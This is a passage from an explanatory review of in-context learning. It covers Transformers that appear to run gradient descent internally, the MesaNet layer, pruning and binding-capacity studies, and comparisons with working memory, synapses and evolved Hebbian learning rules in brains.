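The next layer then takes a step to reduce the remaining error. Suppose the rule is y = 2x, the context contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the step size is 0.2. The model has to predict y for x = 3, and the correct answer is 6.

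| Layers applied | Unexplained output at x = 1 | Unexplained output at x = 2 | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.25 |

Both examples are available from the start, so more memory would not help the one-layer model. A step size of 0.4 would reach the right answer in one layer, but training fixes the step size before the model sees the examples. On the examples (2, 4) and (4, 8), which also follow y = 2x, a step size of 0.4 would give y = 8x. When each example has several input numbers, even the best step size for a particular set of examples usually leaves some error after one step.

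Von Oswald and colleagues also checked whether training produces these weights. They trained a single linear attention layer on problems with ten examples of ten input numbers each. It performed as well as one step of gradient descent with the best fixed step size. After a correction for scale, its weights were so close to the constructed ones that averaging the two sets left the error unchanged.

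Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour matched a variant of gradient descent in which each layer also adjusts the inputs. This adjustment corrects for the error being more sensitive to changes in some directions of W than in others. So the number of layers limits the number of steps, but training can make each step more effective.

A model can be made deeper without adding parameters by passing the data through one layer repeatedly. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained models this way. Two passes did better than two steps of plain gradient descent. But ten passes through one layer did worse than five layers with separate weights, probably because separate layers can each learn their own step size and input adjustment.

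These experiments put each input and its output into one token. When they are separate tokens, as words are, the model first has to join them. A two-layer Transformer trained on separate tokens matched one gradient step rather than two, and took about ten times as long to train. Its first layer appeared to copy each output into the position of its input, much as the first head in an induction circuit copies the previous token. A model may therefore use some of its depth to arrange the examples before it can learn from them.

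Von Oswald and colleagues call such Transformers mesa-optimisers because they fit a model to the context while their own weights stay fixed. The label is more convincing for Transformers with several layers than for those with one, because a single gradient descent step from zero only adds up the known outputs, weighted by how closely their inputs match the new one, and a model can do that without repeated improvement. The evidence also comes from small models and simple problems. Transformers with ordinary softmax attention, which turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one, resembled gradient descent less closely than those with linear attention.

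### Different algorithms at different depths

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary Transformers' predictions on similar problems with those of standard algorithms. Each problem had up to 40 examples, each with eight input numbers. With fewer than eight examples, many rules fit the data perfectly and different algorithms make different predictions, so the researchers could see which algorithm the Transformer resembled.

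The best model, with 16 layers and a width of 512, closely matched ordinary least squares. This method minimises the squared error exactly and, when several rules fit equally well, gives the one with the smallest weights. The model matched nearest neighbours and a single step of gradient descent much less closely.

The algorithm that a model resembled most changed with its depth:

| Layers | Closest standard algorithm |
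|---|---|
| 1 | One step of gradient descent, though not a close match |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Ordinary least squares |

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights to the squared error, so it gives smaller weights than least squares. In the example with y = 2x, one layer gives a weight of 1 and two layers give 1.5. Ridge regression gives the same weights if the penalty added to the summed squared error is 5 times the squared weight in the first case and 5/3 times in the second. A gradient method with few layers can therefore look like ridge regression, and with more layers it approaches least squares. The three stages may reflect one procedure getting closer to its final answer rather than three different algorithms, and comparing predictions can't determine which is true.

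A shortage of state is unlikely to explain the results at low depth. Each example contains only nine numbers, while even one layer of width 64 stores 128 numbers for every token. However, Akyürek and colleagues chose the best width and number of heads separately for each depth, so the models may have differed in these as well as in depth.

Width had a similar effect. Models behaved roughly like ridge regression once their width reached 16 for problems with eight input numbers, and 32 for problems with 16. A Transformer can provably add one example to an exact ridge solution if its width grows with the square of the number of inputs. The trained models needed less width than this, perhaps because they found a more efficient procedure.

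Akyürek and colleagues also trained small networks to read intermediate results from each layer's vectors in a trained 16-layer model. The sum of each input times its output, which many regression methods calculate early on, became readable around layer 7, and the least-squares weights around layer 12. This order fits a calculation that builds up over many layers, although the model doesn't necessarily use every quantity that can be read from its vectors.

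### A layer that solves the regression outright

If each layer takes only one step because of its design, a different design could do more. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built a layer that solves the whole regression before producing its output. It keeps two running totals, one of values times keys and one of keys times keys:

G = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ and H = Σᵢ kᵢ kᵢᵀ

(The actual layer also includes gates that control how much it writes and forgets.) For a query q, the layer returns

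G (H + Λ)⁻¹ q,

where Λ is a small penalty that keeps the solution stable. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), G is 10 and H is 5, so with a negligible penalty one layer finds the weight 10/5 = 2 and predicts 6 for x = 3. It keeps only the two totals, not the examples.

The layer finds the solution with the conjugate gradient method, which refines an estimate over several steps, normally 30 in these models. With no steps, the layer becomes ordinary gated linear attention. Unlike standard layers, it can use more or fewer steps without changing its parameters or the size of its state.

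When von Oswald and colleagues reduced the number of steps per calculation in a trained language model with 1 billion parameters, its predictions got worse, especially late in the text. A rule that stopped each calculation once it was accurate enough worked as well as 30 steps but used about nine on average. At least in a model trained to rely on these steps, extra computation helps it use a given state better.

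The comparison with other architectures is less controlled. All the models in the table have about 1 billion parameters and were trained on the same 50 billion tokens, but MesaNet stores a second total, which doubles the layer's state when keys and values are equally long. The figures in the table are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Finding information in the context | Unscrambling words, 100 examples |
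|---|---|---|
| Delta rule | 40.46 | 7.93 |
| Delta rule with a forget gate | 39.54 | 8.90 |
| MesaNet | 41.79 | 10.10 |
| Transformer with a window of 1,024 tokens | 40.84 | 6.66 |
| Transformer | 52.27 | 6.98 |

MesaNet was the best of the fixed-state models on both tests. It beat the Transformer at unscrambling words, but was worse at learning to translate from examples and far behind at finding information. Although MesaNet solves a regression exactly, its fixed-size state doesn't have room for every detail of a text.

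In MesaNet, engineers built in the solver, and training determined only which regression problems it would solve. MesaNet therefore only weakly tests whether optimisers arise on their own, but it usefully shows that a learner's abilities can depend on how much it computes as well as how much it stores.

### Removing parameters from language models

The belief that in-context learning depends on parameter count comes largely from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its larger versions generally gained more from examples in the prompt than its smaller ones. Its developers had thought this plausible because in-context learning involves absorbing many skills and tasks into a model's parameters.

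That reasoning combines two uses of parameters, learning from the examples and storing the knowledge that a task such as translation requires. The word-unscrambling test doesn't separate them either. MesaNet's score on it rose from 6.22 per cent with 400 million parameters to 10.10 per cent with 1 billion. The larger model may have learned better from the examples, or it may have stored more knowledge of how words are spelled.

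In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tried to separate recalling stored facts from using information in the prompt. They took four language models with 13 to 33 billion parameters and removed growing fractions of the weights. Their main pruning method adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's outputs close to the original, without further training. Some test questions required stored facts, and others came with a text that contained the answer. In one set, the text contradicted the real fact and the model had to follow the text. They also gave the models 32 examples of an arbitrary rule that assigned lists of four whole numbers to classes.

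The table shows how much Jin and colleagues could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5 per cent of its original value.

| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions, no text | 30% |
| Web questions, no text | 40% |
| Trivia questions, answer in the text | 50% |
| Search questions, answer in the text | 60% |
| Questions with a text that contradicts the facts | 70% |
| Learning a linear rule | 60% |
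| Learning a rule from a small neural network | 60% |
| Learning a decision tree | 70% |

Pruning of this kind leaves the number of layers and their width unchanged, so the key-value cache stays the same size. The experiment therefore varies the number of active parameters while holding the state size constant, which ordinary comparisons of large and small models don't do. The results suggest that in-context learning needs fewer parameters than factual recall. Jin and colleagues propose that the number of parameters needed to recall facts grows with the number of facts, while one compact learning procedure can serve many tasks.

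The 5 per cent limit makes some of the losses look smaller than they are. On a task with two classes, guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. A fall from 80 to 76 per cent would be within the limit, but it would remove 13 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing. A model with 33 billion parameters still has about 13 billion after losing 60 per cent of its weights. Pruning also shows only how many weights a model needs to run a learning procedure it already has. Training may need a larger network to find that procedure.

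Jin and colleagues therefore also compared separately trained models from one family, OPT. The 13-billion-parameter model was clearly worse at recalling facts than the 30-billion-parameter one. But even the 6.7-billion-parameter model was almost as good as the largest at learning from examples and at answering questions whose answers were in the text. The smaller models have less state as well as fewer parameters, so the result suggests that neither limited performance on these tasks.

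In-context learning could improve with model size even though Olsson and colleagues found that the gain in prediction between the 50th and 500th token stayed near 0.4 across many model sizes. Larger models already predict the 50th token better, and Olsson and colleagues pointed out that the same gain is probably harder to achieve from a better starting point.

### How many pairs a language model can keep apart

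A more demanding test does show a strong relationship with model size. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested language models on associative recall using pairs they call bindings, each of which assigned an arbitrary task to an entity.

As a measure of recall capacity, they used the number of bindings at which accuracy falls halfway from its level with one binding to chance. Among eleven models with up to 3 billion parameters, this capacity grew as

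K₅₀ = c N^0.82,

where N is the number of parameters. On this estimate, doubling the parameters multiplies capacity by about 1.8, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 6.6. The fit explains 73 per cent of the variation on a logarithmic scale. With only four model families in the fit, the exponent is uncertain, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.67 to 1.25. A different measure, based on the whole accuracy curve, also increased with size.

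Differences between the tasks and the models' training may explain why this seems to conflict with the results on invented languages with simple rules, where a 303-thousand-parameter model eventually matched one 500 times its size. A model can combine many observations to learn one of those languages, but each binding appears only once. The small model was also trained specifically on invented languages, while the language models in the binding test had no training on the task.

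Size didn't predict capacity well in every family. In a coarser test of 30 models with up to 12 billion parameters, Ravulapalli and Chadha recorded the smallest number of bindings at which accuracy fell below the halfway point. The test could register values only up to 24.

| Model family | Parameters | Bindings at the halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 3 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 4 |
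| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 6 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 4 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 500 million | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 16 |

The median was 3 for families from before 2023 and 16 for more recent ones. The models differ in training data, architecture and much else, so this comparison doesn't identify what improved. Exceptions included an older 6.7-billion-parameter model that reached 24. In the more precise test, smaller models from old and new families did not clearly differ after allowing for size, but only three of those models were recent.

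These numbers are far below what a Transformer's cache could hold. Recording 24 choices from 25 possible tasks takes about 111 bits, less than four 32-bit numbers, and the cache keeps many numbers for every token. A model with 12 billion parameters that begins to fail at four bindings hasn't run out of space in its cache. Ravulapalli and Chadha show that we can't tell from accuracy alone whether such a model failed to store the bindings in a usable form or failed to find them.

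Distracting text also made retrieval harder. With eight bindings, adding 256 tokens of filler before the question reduced the median accuracy of eight models from 0.54 to 0.20. A Transformer's cache still contains the earlier tokens after the filler, so its raw memory hasn't shrunk.

Direct training on the task shows that some of this has little to do with parameter count. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained Transformers with about 5 million parameters from scratch to handle around 3.7 bindings. Extending the formula to that size gives 0.14, or 26 times fewer. They warn against treating this as a 26-fold gain from training, because the 3.7 figure measures how many bindings a model can learn to handle in training, while the 0.14 figure measures accuracy without training on the task. A capacity below one binding also has no meaning under their definition. The result does show that a few million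 parameters are enough for a few bindings.

In two separate implementations, doubling the number of bindings multiplied the typical training time by roughly four to six among the runs that succeeded. A model trained on ordinary text may therefore have enough parameters and state to handle more bindings than it ever learns to.

### Parameters and state grow together

A relationship between parameters and in-context learning could partly be a relationship between state and in-context learning. In a standard Transformer with L layers of width d, each layer has about 4d² weights for attention and 8d² for the feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The cache stores one key and one value of total length d per layer. Leaving out the vocabulary,

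parameters ≈ 12 L d², and cache per token = 2 L d.

Designers usually make larger models both deeper and wider. If depth grows in proportion to width d, parameters grow as d³ and the cache per token as d². The cache per token therefore grows as parameters to the power 2/3, a result derived from arithmetic rather than experiment.

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|
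| 24 | 2,048 | 1.2 billion | 98,304 numbers |
| 48 | 4,096 | 9.7 billion | 393,216 numbers |

Doubling both dimensions gives eight times as many parameters and four times as much state, so state grows as N^0.67. The binding result, in which capacity grows as N^0.82, would then imply that capacity grows as state to the power 1.23. The reported interval for the capacity exponent extends down to 0.67, at which capacity would be almost exactly proportional to state. The data therefore can't distinguish well between a law based on parameters and the law based on state that Kirsch and colleagues' finding would suggest.

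The power of 2/3 applies only when a Transformer's width and depth grow in proportion. If only the width grows, state rises as the square root of the parameter count, and if only the depth grows, state rises in proportion to the parameter count. Many recent models also share one set of keys and values among several attention heads, which makes the cache much smaller. If the amount of shared key and value data per layer stays fixed as width and depth grow together, state rises only as the parameter count to the power 1/3. Qwen2.5, one of the four families in the binding fit, shares keys and values among heads. Ravulapalli and Chadha don't report cache sizes, so the restated law is only a rough guide.

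State size doesn't explain what limited the Pythia models either. From the smallest to the largest in the table, parameter count rose 29-fold and the cache per token grew several-fold, but capacity hardly changed.

To separate the effects of parameter count and state size, researchers would have to train models in which the two vary independently. For example, in a Transformer of width d = 2,048 with 16 attention heads, letting each group of eight heads share keys and values cuts the state (the key-value cache) to an eighth of its size and removes 1.75d² weights per layer. Adding the same number of weights to the feed-forward networks restores the original parameter count and keeps the computation per token almost the same.

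A third model could keep the original cache but shrink each feed-forward network from 8d² weights to 2d², which halves the parameters. This also reduces computation, but a fourth model could have many more parameters than the third with the same cache and about the same computation. It would use a mixture of experts, which activates only some of the feed-forward weights for each token.

All four models should have the same depth and training data, and the tests should include both learning a new rule from examples and recalling arbitrary pairs. Some of the training should target these skills directly, because extra state would look useless in a model that had never learned to use it. A separate set of models could vary depth by running the same layers more than once. Each pass would add cached keys and values unless the design limited them, so this comparison would also need to keep the total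 cache size fixed. If accuracy still rose with the number of passes, the extra processing steps would be the likely cause.

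## Working memory, synapses and the genome in brains

Brains are relevant because they are the best-known learners produced by an outer optimising process. Evolution selects genomes over many generations, and each animal learns during its life while its genome stays the same. If evolution is the base optimiser, the genome corresponds to a network's parameters and a lifetime to a single task. However, researchers cannot vary the parts of a brain one at a time, as they could with a Transformer.

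The brain's counterpart to the state is less obvious. Animals retain information from experience in at least two ways. Working memory, the small amount of information held ready for use over seconds, depends largely on the ongoing activity of neurons. Synapses, the connections between neurons, change in strength with experience and can keep those changes for years. Synapses can hold far more information than working memory, so whether brains look like learners with a large state depends on which of the two we count as the state.

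### How many items people can hold

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind. Nelson Cowan reviewed later experiments in 2001 and put the limit at about four. Miller's figure is higher because people silently repeat items to themselves and group them into familiar units, or chunks. Someone who knows the American agencies can remember the letters F-B-I-C-I-A-N-S-A as three chunks instead of nine items. *Evolution of Working Memory* (Carruthers, 2014) stresses that the experiments behind the lower figure took great care to exclude both strategies.

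One common test shows a person N coloured squares for a fraction of a second. After a short delay, one square reappears, and the person says whether its colour has changed. Suppose the person remembers K of the squares and, when tested on a forgotten one, guesses "changed" with probability g. The probabilities of reporting a real change (H) and a false one (F) are then

H = K/N + (1 − K/N) g and F = (1 − K/N) g.

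Subtracting the false-alarm rate F from the hit rate H corrects for guessing and gives K = N(H − F), where K is the estimated number of squares remembered out of N. With eight squares, someone who notices 60 per cent of changes and wrongly reports a change in 10 per cent of trials without one has a K of 4. The formula assumes that people either remember a square or forget it. Some psychologists think that people instead spread a limited resource over all the squares and remember each one less precisely as the number grows.

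Four items contain very little information. If each is one of 1,000 possibilities, they take about 40 bits to record, and four words from a vocabulary of 30,000 take about 60. A word may bring much more to mind, but that knowledge was already in long-term memory. The 48-unit LSTM that learned to play bandits had 3,072 bits of state, though the comparison is rough because K measures what a person can report, not what the neurons could store. Language models likewise keep far fewer bindings distinct than their caches have room for.

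Human working memory is therefore not large in absolute terms, so anyone who attributes human learning to a large working memory must mean that it is larger than other animals'.

### Estimates for chimpanzees

The anthropologist Dwight Read (2008) argued in *Working Memory* that chimpanzees can hold only two items in mind, or at most three. His best-known evidence comes from chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea, which crack nuts by placing them on one loose stone and hitting them with another. About a quarter of the chimpanzees never learn to do this, despite years of watching others. Some put the nut on the stone but hit it with a fist, and others hit it with a stone but leave it on the ground. Read argued that these chimpanzees fail because they can keep only two of the three objects (anvil, nut and hammer) in mind.

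Carruthers objected that the chimpanzees might not understand the physical forces involved. In reply, Read, Manrique and Walker (2021), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, pointed to the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire, where the anvils are exposed tree roots and every chimpanzee learns to crack nuts. They think a root that is always in place doesn't take up working memory, so a working memory of two items is enough. This explanation is reasonable, but a fixed anvil also makes the task physically easier. None of the 13 chimpanzees in a zoo experiment learned to crack nuts, and Read and colleagues attribute that to age, not memory, so failure at this task can evidently have several causes.

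A card-matching game provides more direct evidence. Players turned over hidden pictures on a screen and had to remember them to find the pairs. When the pictures were abstract dot patterns, chimpanzees did slightly better than chance with two or three pairs and no better than chance with four. People did increasingly better than chance as the number of pairs grew.

Read and colleagues also compare chimpanzees with children. They take how long infants aged 7 to 12 months can remember where something is, extend the trend in a straight line to age 12, and rescale it so that a 12-year-old holds seven items. They use this line to convert other test results into items. In one test, an animal or a child pours or spits water into a tube until a peanut floats within reach. Chimpanzees performed between four- and five-year-olds, which converts to a working memory of 2.1 to 2.7 items. But they acknowledge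 that the peanut test doesn't directly involve working memory. The same line also works out to about a quarter of an item for an 11-month-old, while Carruthers cites experiments in which infants of that age kept track of three.

The usual comparison of two items for chimpanzees with seven for people also exaggerates the gap. Seven is Miller's figure, which includes the benefits of repetition and grouping. With Cowan's estimate of four, the human advantage is at most about twofold, even if Read's estimate for chimpanzees is correct.

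Carruthers thinks the limits may not differ at all. In one experiment, a macaque reproduced the first three positions in a sequence after delays of several seconds but did no better than chance on the fourth. In another, monkeys watched pieces of food go into two containers. They could tell three pieces from four but not three from five, which suggests they lost track beyond four. Read and colleagues reply that judging which container holds more isn't a pure test of storage. Carruthers concedes that the macaque may have rehearsed its planned movements, in which case its true limit could be one or two items. No one had given people and apes the same storage test that prevented rehearsal and grouping, so neither estimate is secure.

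### Practice and the number-masking task

The most famous result seems to favour chimpanzees. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007) showed numerals at random positions on a screen, then covered them with white squares. Participants had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. A young chimpanzee named Ayumu got about 80 per cent of the sequences right even when the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds. University students with little practice did much worse.

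Practice explains much of the difference. Read and colleagues report that people who had the same training as the chimpanzee Ayumu reached 90 per cent. Carruthers adds that the task may not require working memory. Ayumu completed each sequence within about two seconds, and an image can last that long in sensory memory without attention. On some trials a noise distracted Ayumu for several seconds, but he still finished correctly, which suggests a form of memory more durable than working memory.

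An earlier version of the task shows how hard it is to infer memory capacity from accuracy. Ayumu's mother, Ai, ordered five numerals correctly in 65 per cent of 20 trials. She could see all five while touching the first, so she had to remember the order of the other four. A player who remembered the next two and guessed between the last two would be right half the time, and over 20 trials 65 per cent isn't reliably different from half. Read and colleagues conclude that Ai could hold two items. But a player who could hold all four and lost concentration on a third of the trials would score about the same.

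### Did a larger working memory make modern thinking possible?

The psychologist Frederick Coolidge and the archaeologist Thomas Wynn have argued that working memory improved in the relatively recent human past, and that this made modern planning and culture possible. The book chapter *Did a Small but Significant Enhancement in Working-memory Capacity …* (2007) argues that even a small improvement could have had large effects. Read and colleagues argue that working memory grew over the much longer period since the human and chimpanzee lines separated, and they link this growth to the increasing complexity of stone tools.

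"Capacity" here includes controlled attention as well as storage. The 2007 chapter illustrates this with the reading-span test, in which people read a series of sentences and then recall the last word of each. Reading each new sentence interferes with the words already stored, so a high score requires both. In a network, controlled attention would be closer to better rules for writing to and reading from the state than to a larger state.

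Carruthers builds his account on this distinction. He thinks storage limits are probably similar across primates, and that people differ from other primates in how well they resist interference, direct attention and rehearse. People can also talk to themselves silently, which other animals can't. As evidence, he notes that simple storage tests don't reliably predict human reasoning ability, while tests that combine storage with distraction do. Similarly, general learning ability in mice correlates strongly with selective attention, moderately with working memory capacity, and not at all with how long they can retain an item.

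Studies of birds also challenge the idea that humans differ from other animals because they can store more in working memory. Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, tested two crows on a task adapted from one for rhesus monkeys and estimated their capacity at about four items, similar to the monkeys'. *Age and Species Comparisons of Visual Mental Manipulation Ability* reports that a grey parrot matched human adults on most tests of tracking objects as they moved out of sight. If crows, monkeys and people can all hold about four items, storage capacity can't explain abilities that only people have, such as writing books.

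*A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (Lind, Vinken and colleagues, 2023) discusses the idea that animals recognise and remember sequences less accurately than people do, which would limit any later reasoning about those sequences. This explanation also concerns what memory records rather than how many items it can hold.

### A learning algorithm in the prefrontal cortex

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, whose group had trained the bandit networks of 2016, proposed in 2018 that brain activity can run a learned learning algorithm. They placed it in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and working memory, and the deeper structures it connects to. In the standard theory, dopamine signals how much better or worse a reward was than expected, and this signal gradually changes the synapses behind the action. Wang and colleagues suggested that over many related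 tasks, these slow changes train the prefrontal network to learn faster, through its activity alone.

The base optimiser in this proposal is dopamine-driven learning, not evolution, so both levels of learning happen within one lifetime. Evolution would be a third level that shaped the dopamine system.

The group tested the idea by comparing trained LSTMs with earlier results from animals. In one monkey experiment, the reward occasionally switched from one target to the other. After a monkey discovered that one target's value had changed, its dopamine neurons also responded differently to the other target, before the monkey had tried it again. A system that only strengthened rewarded actions would have had to learn about each target separately. The LSTM reproduced the response because its state could record that the reward had switched.

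This fits the proposal, but an animal might also infer the swap with a mechanism that evolution supplied directly. The simulations provide little evidence about size, since they used small networks on tasks with little to remember. The two-armed bandit requires four counts, which even a four-item working memory could in principle hold.

How much the prefrontal cortex stores is also uncertain. Many neuroscientists now think that sensory regions hold the contents of working memory and that the prefrontal cortex directs attention to them. In that case, the prefrontal cortex would supply much of the learning procedure, but much of the state would be stored elsewhere. Neural activity also can't be the whole state, because animals need synapses to retain what they learn from one day to the next.

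### Comparing the genome with the synapses

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, or two bits, which makes 6.2 billion bits. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, and one estimate puts the information in the strength of a synapse at 4.7 bits. The ratio is

(4.7 × 10¹⁴) / (6.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 75,000.

By this count, the brain has about 75,000 bits of modifiable state for every bit in the genome. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's network of tiny LSTMs had about a hundred state variables per parameter.

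Both totals are rough estimates. The figure of 4.7 bits per synapse comes from a small sample of rat brain, in which researchers could distinguish about 26 sizes of synapse (log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7). Human synapses may differ, and a synapse that can take 26 sizes doesn't necessarily use them to store what the animal has learned. To fill 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits in 30 years, a person would have to learn about half a million bits every second. The number of synapses is also uncertain. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2021) uses round figures of up to 10¹² synapses and 10⁹ base pairs, which lower the ratio to about 2,400.

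Other corrections raise the ratio. Natural selection seems to preserve only about a tenth of the human genome, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. The calculation also leaves out which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of every synapse's target would be nearly eight times as long as a list of the strengths. The exact ratio therefore means little, but the synapses could hold far more information than the genome under any of these assumptions.

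### What the genomic bottleneck implies

A genome can't list every connection in a large brain, so it must contain compact rules for building the brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019 and suggested that it may be useful, because it favours circuits that work in many situations over ones that fit a particular case.

The genome contains much less information than the brain's synapses, so it doesn't specify each synapse separately. This difference alone doesn't establish how much of the remaining detail comes from experience, how much from repeated building rules and how much from chance. A short rule can build a large structure without any learning, much as a short program can draw an intricate pattern. Zador argued that most animal behaviour is innate, and that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains.

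### Evolving a rule for every connection

Several groups have tried to evolve learning rules for artificial networks whose connections change during a task. Most start from an idea of the psychologist Donald Hebb, that the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together. In the usual general form, a connection of strength w from a neuron with activity x to one with activity y changes by

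Δw = η (A x y + B x + C y + D).

Evolution sets the five coefficients, and the connections then change according to the rule. If every connection has the same A and η, the first term adds the outer product of the input and output activities. Linear attention updates its matrix in the same way, so it can be described as a layer of synapses that change as the layer reads its input.

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, evolved separate Hebbian coefficients for every connection. Connection strengths were random at the start of each episode, so the network had to develop its behaviour during the episode. It learned to drive a simulated car and control a four-legged robot. A version with only the A coefficient failed at driving, while the richer rules succeeded. But this design is the reverse of a genomic bottleneck, because evolution has to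 set five numbers for each connection instead of one.

In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* (2020), Palm, Najarro and Risi asked whether fewer learning rules would make the learner more general. They let many connections share a rule and evolved both the rules and which rule each connection used. They trained simulated robots with several body shapes and planned to test them with a new one. The table shows the average distance the robots travelled.

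| Network | Normal body | Longer front legs, not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 1,545 | 202 |
| LSTM | 1,097 | 314 |
| One rule for each connection | 928 | 364 |
| One rule for every 128 connections | 0 | 0 |

The networks with shared rules didn't learn to walk at all and also failed at driving. Palm and colleagues state that the results don't support their hypothesis. They tried several repairs, and the best raised the distance on the normal body to 555, still far less than the other networks reached.

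They blame the search rather than the principle, because a rule is hard to improve before evolution has decided which connections will use it, and that choice is hard to improve before the rules are any good. The evolved description also wasn't compact, since it needed a separate number for each pairing of a connection with a rule. Joachim Pedersen and Risi had more success in 2021 by first evolving a rule for every connection, then repeatedly merging similar rules and evolving the merged ones further. This greatly reduced the number of rules and improved performance in unfamiliar conditions. A small set of rules may therefore work well but be hard to find without starting from a larger one.

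### Evolving a compact rule

Fan Wang's group, which later built Meta-Language and Maze World, found a simpler way to shorten the rule. They gave coefficients to each neuron rather than each connection, and multiplied the values of the two neurons a connection joins to get that connection's coefficients. For n neurons, the number of evolved coefficients then grows in proportion to n instead of n². Their main network had 64 neurons and 15 inputs, so it had 64 × (64 + 15) = 5,056 changeable connections. Four coefficients per connection would make 20,224, but the compact version needs 828.

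They also gave each layer a neuron, loosely modelled on dopamine, that speeds up or slows down all the changes in that layer. This added only 130 parameters and noticeably improved the results.

Each simulated lifetime consisted of eight attempts at one random maze, in which the agent could see only the cells next to it. In every generation, the researchers tried 360 sets of parameters on 12 mazes. They ran at least 15,000 generations, or about 65 million lifetimes, for each network. In the table, "state" includes both the connections that change and the activity of the neurons.

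| Network | State | Evolved parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 64 units | 128 | 20,805 | Slightly ahead in 9 × 9 mazes, behind in larger ones |
| Separate rules, 64 neurons | 5,120 | 20,743 | Good |
| Compact rule, 64 neurons | 5,120 | 1,347 | Best of the changeable networks with 64 neurons |
| Separate rules, 16 neurons | 512 | 2,119 | Very good up to 15 × 15, reasonable at 21 × 21 |
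| Compact rule, 32 neurons | 1,536 | 707 | Much worse |
| Separate rules, 8 neurons | 192 | 809 | Much worse |
| Simpler Hebbian rule, 64 neurons | 4,160 | 1,481 | Poor |

The 64-neuron network with separate rules has 40 times as much state as the LSTM, but almost the same number of evolved parameters. Networks with changeable connections generally did better in the larger mazes, which take longer to learn. The best of these networks began badly and, in the largest mazes, were still improving at the end. The LSTM began well but stopped improving at about the third attempt.

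The networks' internal changes suggest why. The connection strengths drifted steadily in a direction that depended on the maze, while the neurons' activity fluctuated quickly with no lasting trend. Such a network can keep the maze's layout in its connections and its current position in its activity, whereas the LSTM has to keep both in the same numbers, where they may interfere.

State size doesn't explain all the rows, however. The 16-neuron network did well with 512 numbers of state, while two networks with three and eight times as much state did badly. Both had fewer evolved parameters, and Fan Wang and colleagues conclude that a small rule and a large state help only within limits. A rule can evidently be too simple to use its state. The LSTM was also harder to train, and each result comes from two training runs.

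*Differentiable plasticity* (Miconi, Clune and Stanley, 2018) is an even clearer reason not to explain such results by size alone. For each connection, its networks keep a running average of the product of the two connected neurons' activities and add it to the connection's fixed weight. Gradient descent, not evolution, sets the fixed weights and how much each connection can change. The networks had to memorise random patterns and then restore one of them with half of it missing.

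On a small version of the task, with two patterns of 50 bits each, a network of 51 neurons with changeable connections reached an error below 1 per cent within 2,000 training episodes. An LSTM with 2,050 units needed about 500,000 episodes to solve the task imperfectly, even though it was larger. By calculation, the LSTM has 4,100 state values and nearly 17 million recurrent weights, while the changeable network has about 2,650 state values and 5,200 parameters. Hebbian connections suit this task particularly well because they link the parts of a pattern that occur together, so the known part helps restore the rest.

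### Which comparison fits a brain?

People learn languages, crafts and mathematics with about four items in working memory, and monkeys and crows may hold nearly as many. So if working memory is the state, brains don't support the idea that a good learner needs a large one. Working memory could still limit learning, since people who do well on tests of remembering items despite distraction also tend to reason well, but that link seems to depend more on attention than on how many items they can hold.

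Synapses fit better with the finding that state size predicts learning better than parameter count does. On this view, evolution found a compact genome that builds a brain and controls how its synapses change, and the synapses hold what the animal learns. The experiments with evolved rules show that this arrangement can work with thousands of connections, far fewer than the 100 trillion in a human brain, but they don't show that it works because of its size.

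Counting synapses as state also changes what we are comparing. Synapses are the brain's nearest equivalent to weights but, unlike a meta-trained network's weights, they change throughout life. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's network avoids the problem because it puts a changing state in place of each weight, but a language model can be matched with a brain in two ways:

| If training corresponds to | Weights correspond to | Key-value cache corresponds to |
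|---|---|---|
| Evolution | The genome | Everything an animal learns in its life |
| A lifetime of learning | Synapses | Working memory |

Neither the genome nor the synapses closely match a model's weights. About 390 million weights at 16 bits each contain as many bits as the genome, but large language models have many times more weights and use much of that space to store facts that no animal inherits. If the weights are compared to synapses instead, in-context learning corresponds to what a person can do within a few seconds of thought, but a model's cache can hold thousands of words exactly, which working memory can't. An argument that switches between the two comparisons can make brains seem to support almost any conclusion about model size.

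Brains probably don't divide neatly into weights and state. Some synaptic changes fade within seconds, while others last for decades. Palm and colleagues describe "fast weights" as an attempt to imitate this range. These connections change more slowly than a network's activity but faster than its ordinary weights.

### What one lineage can show

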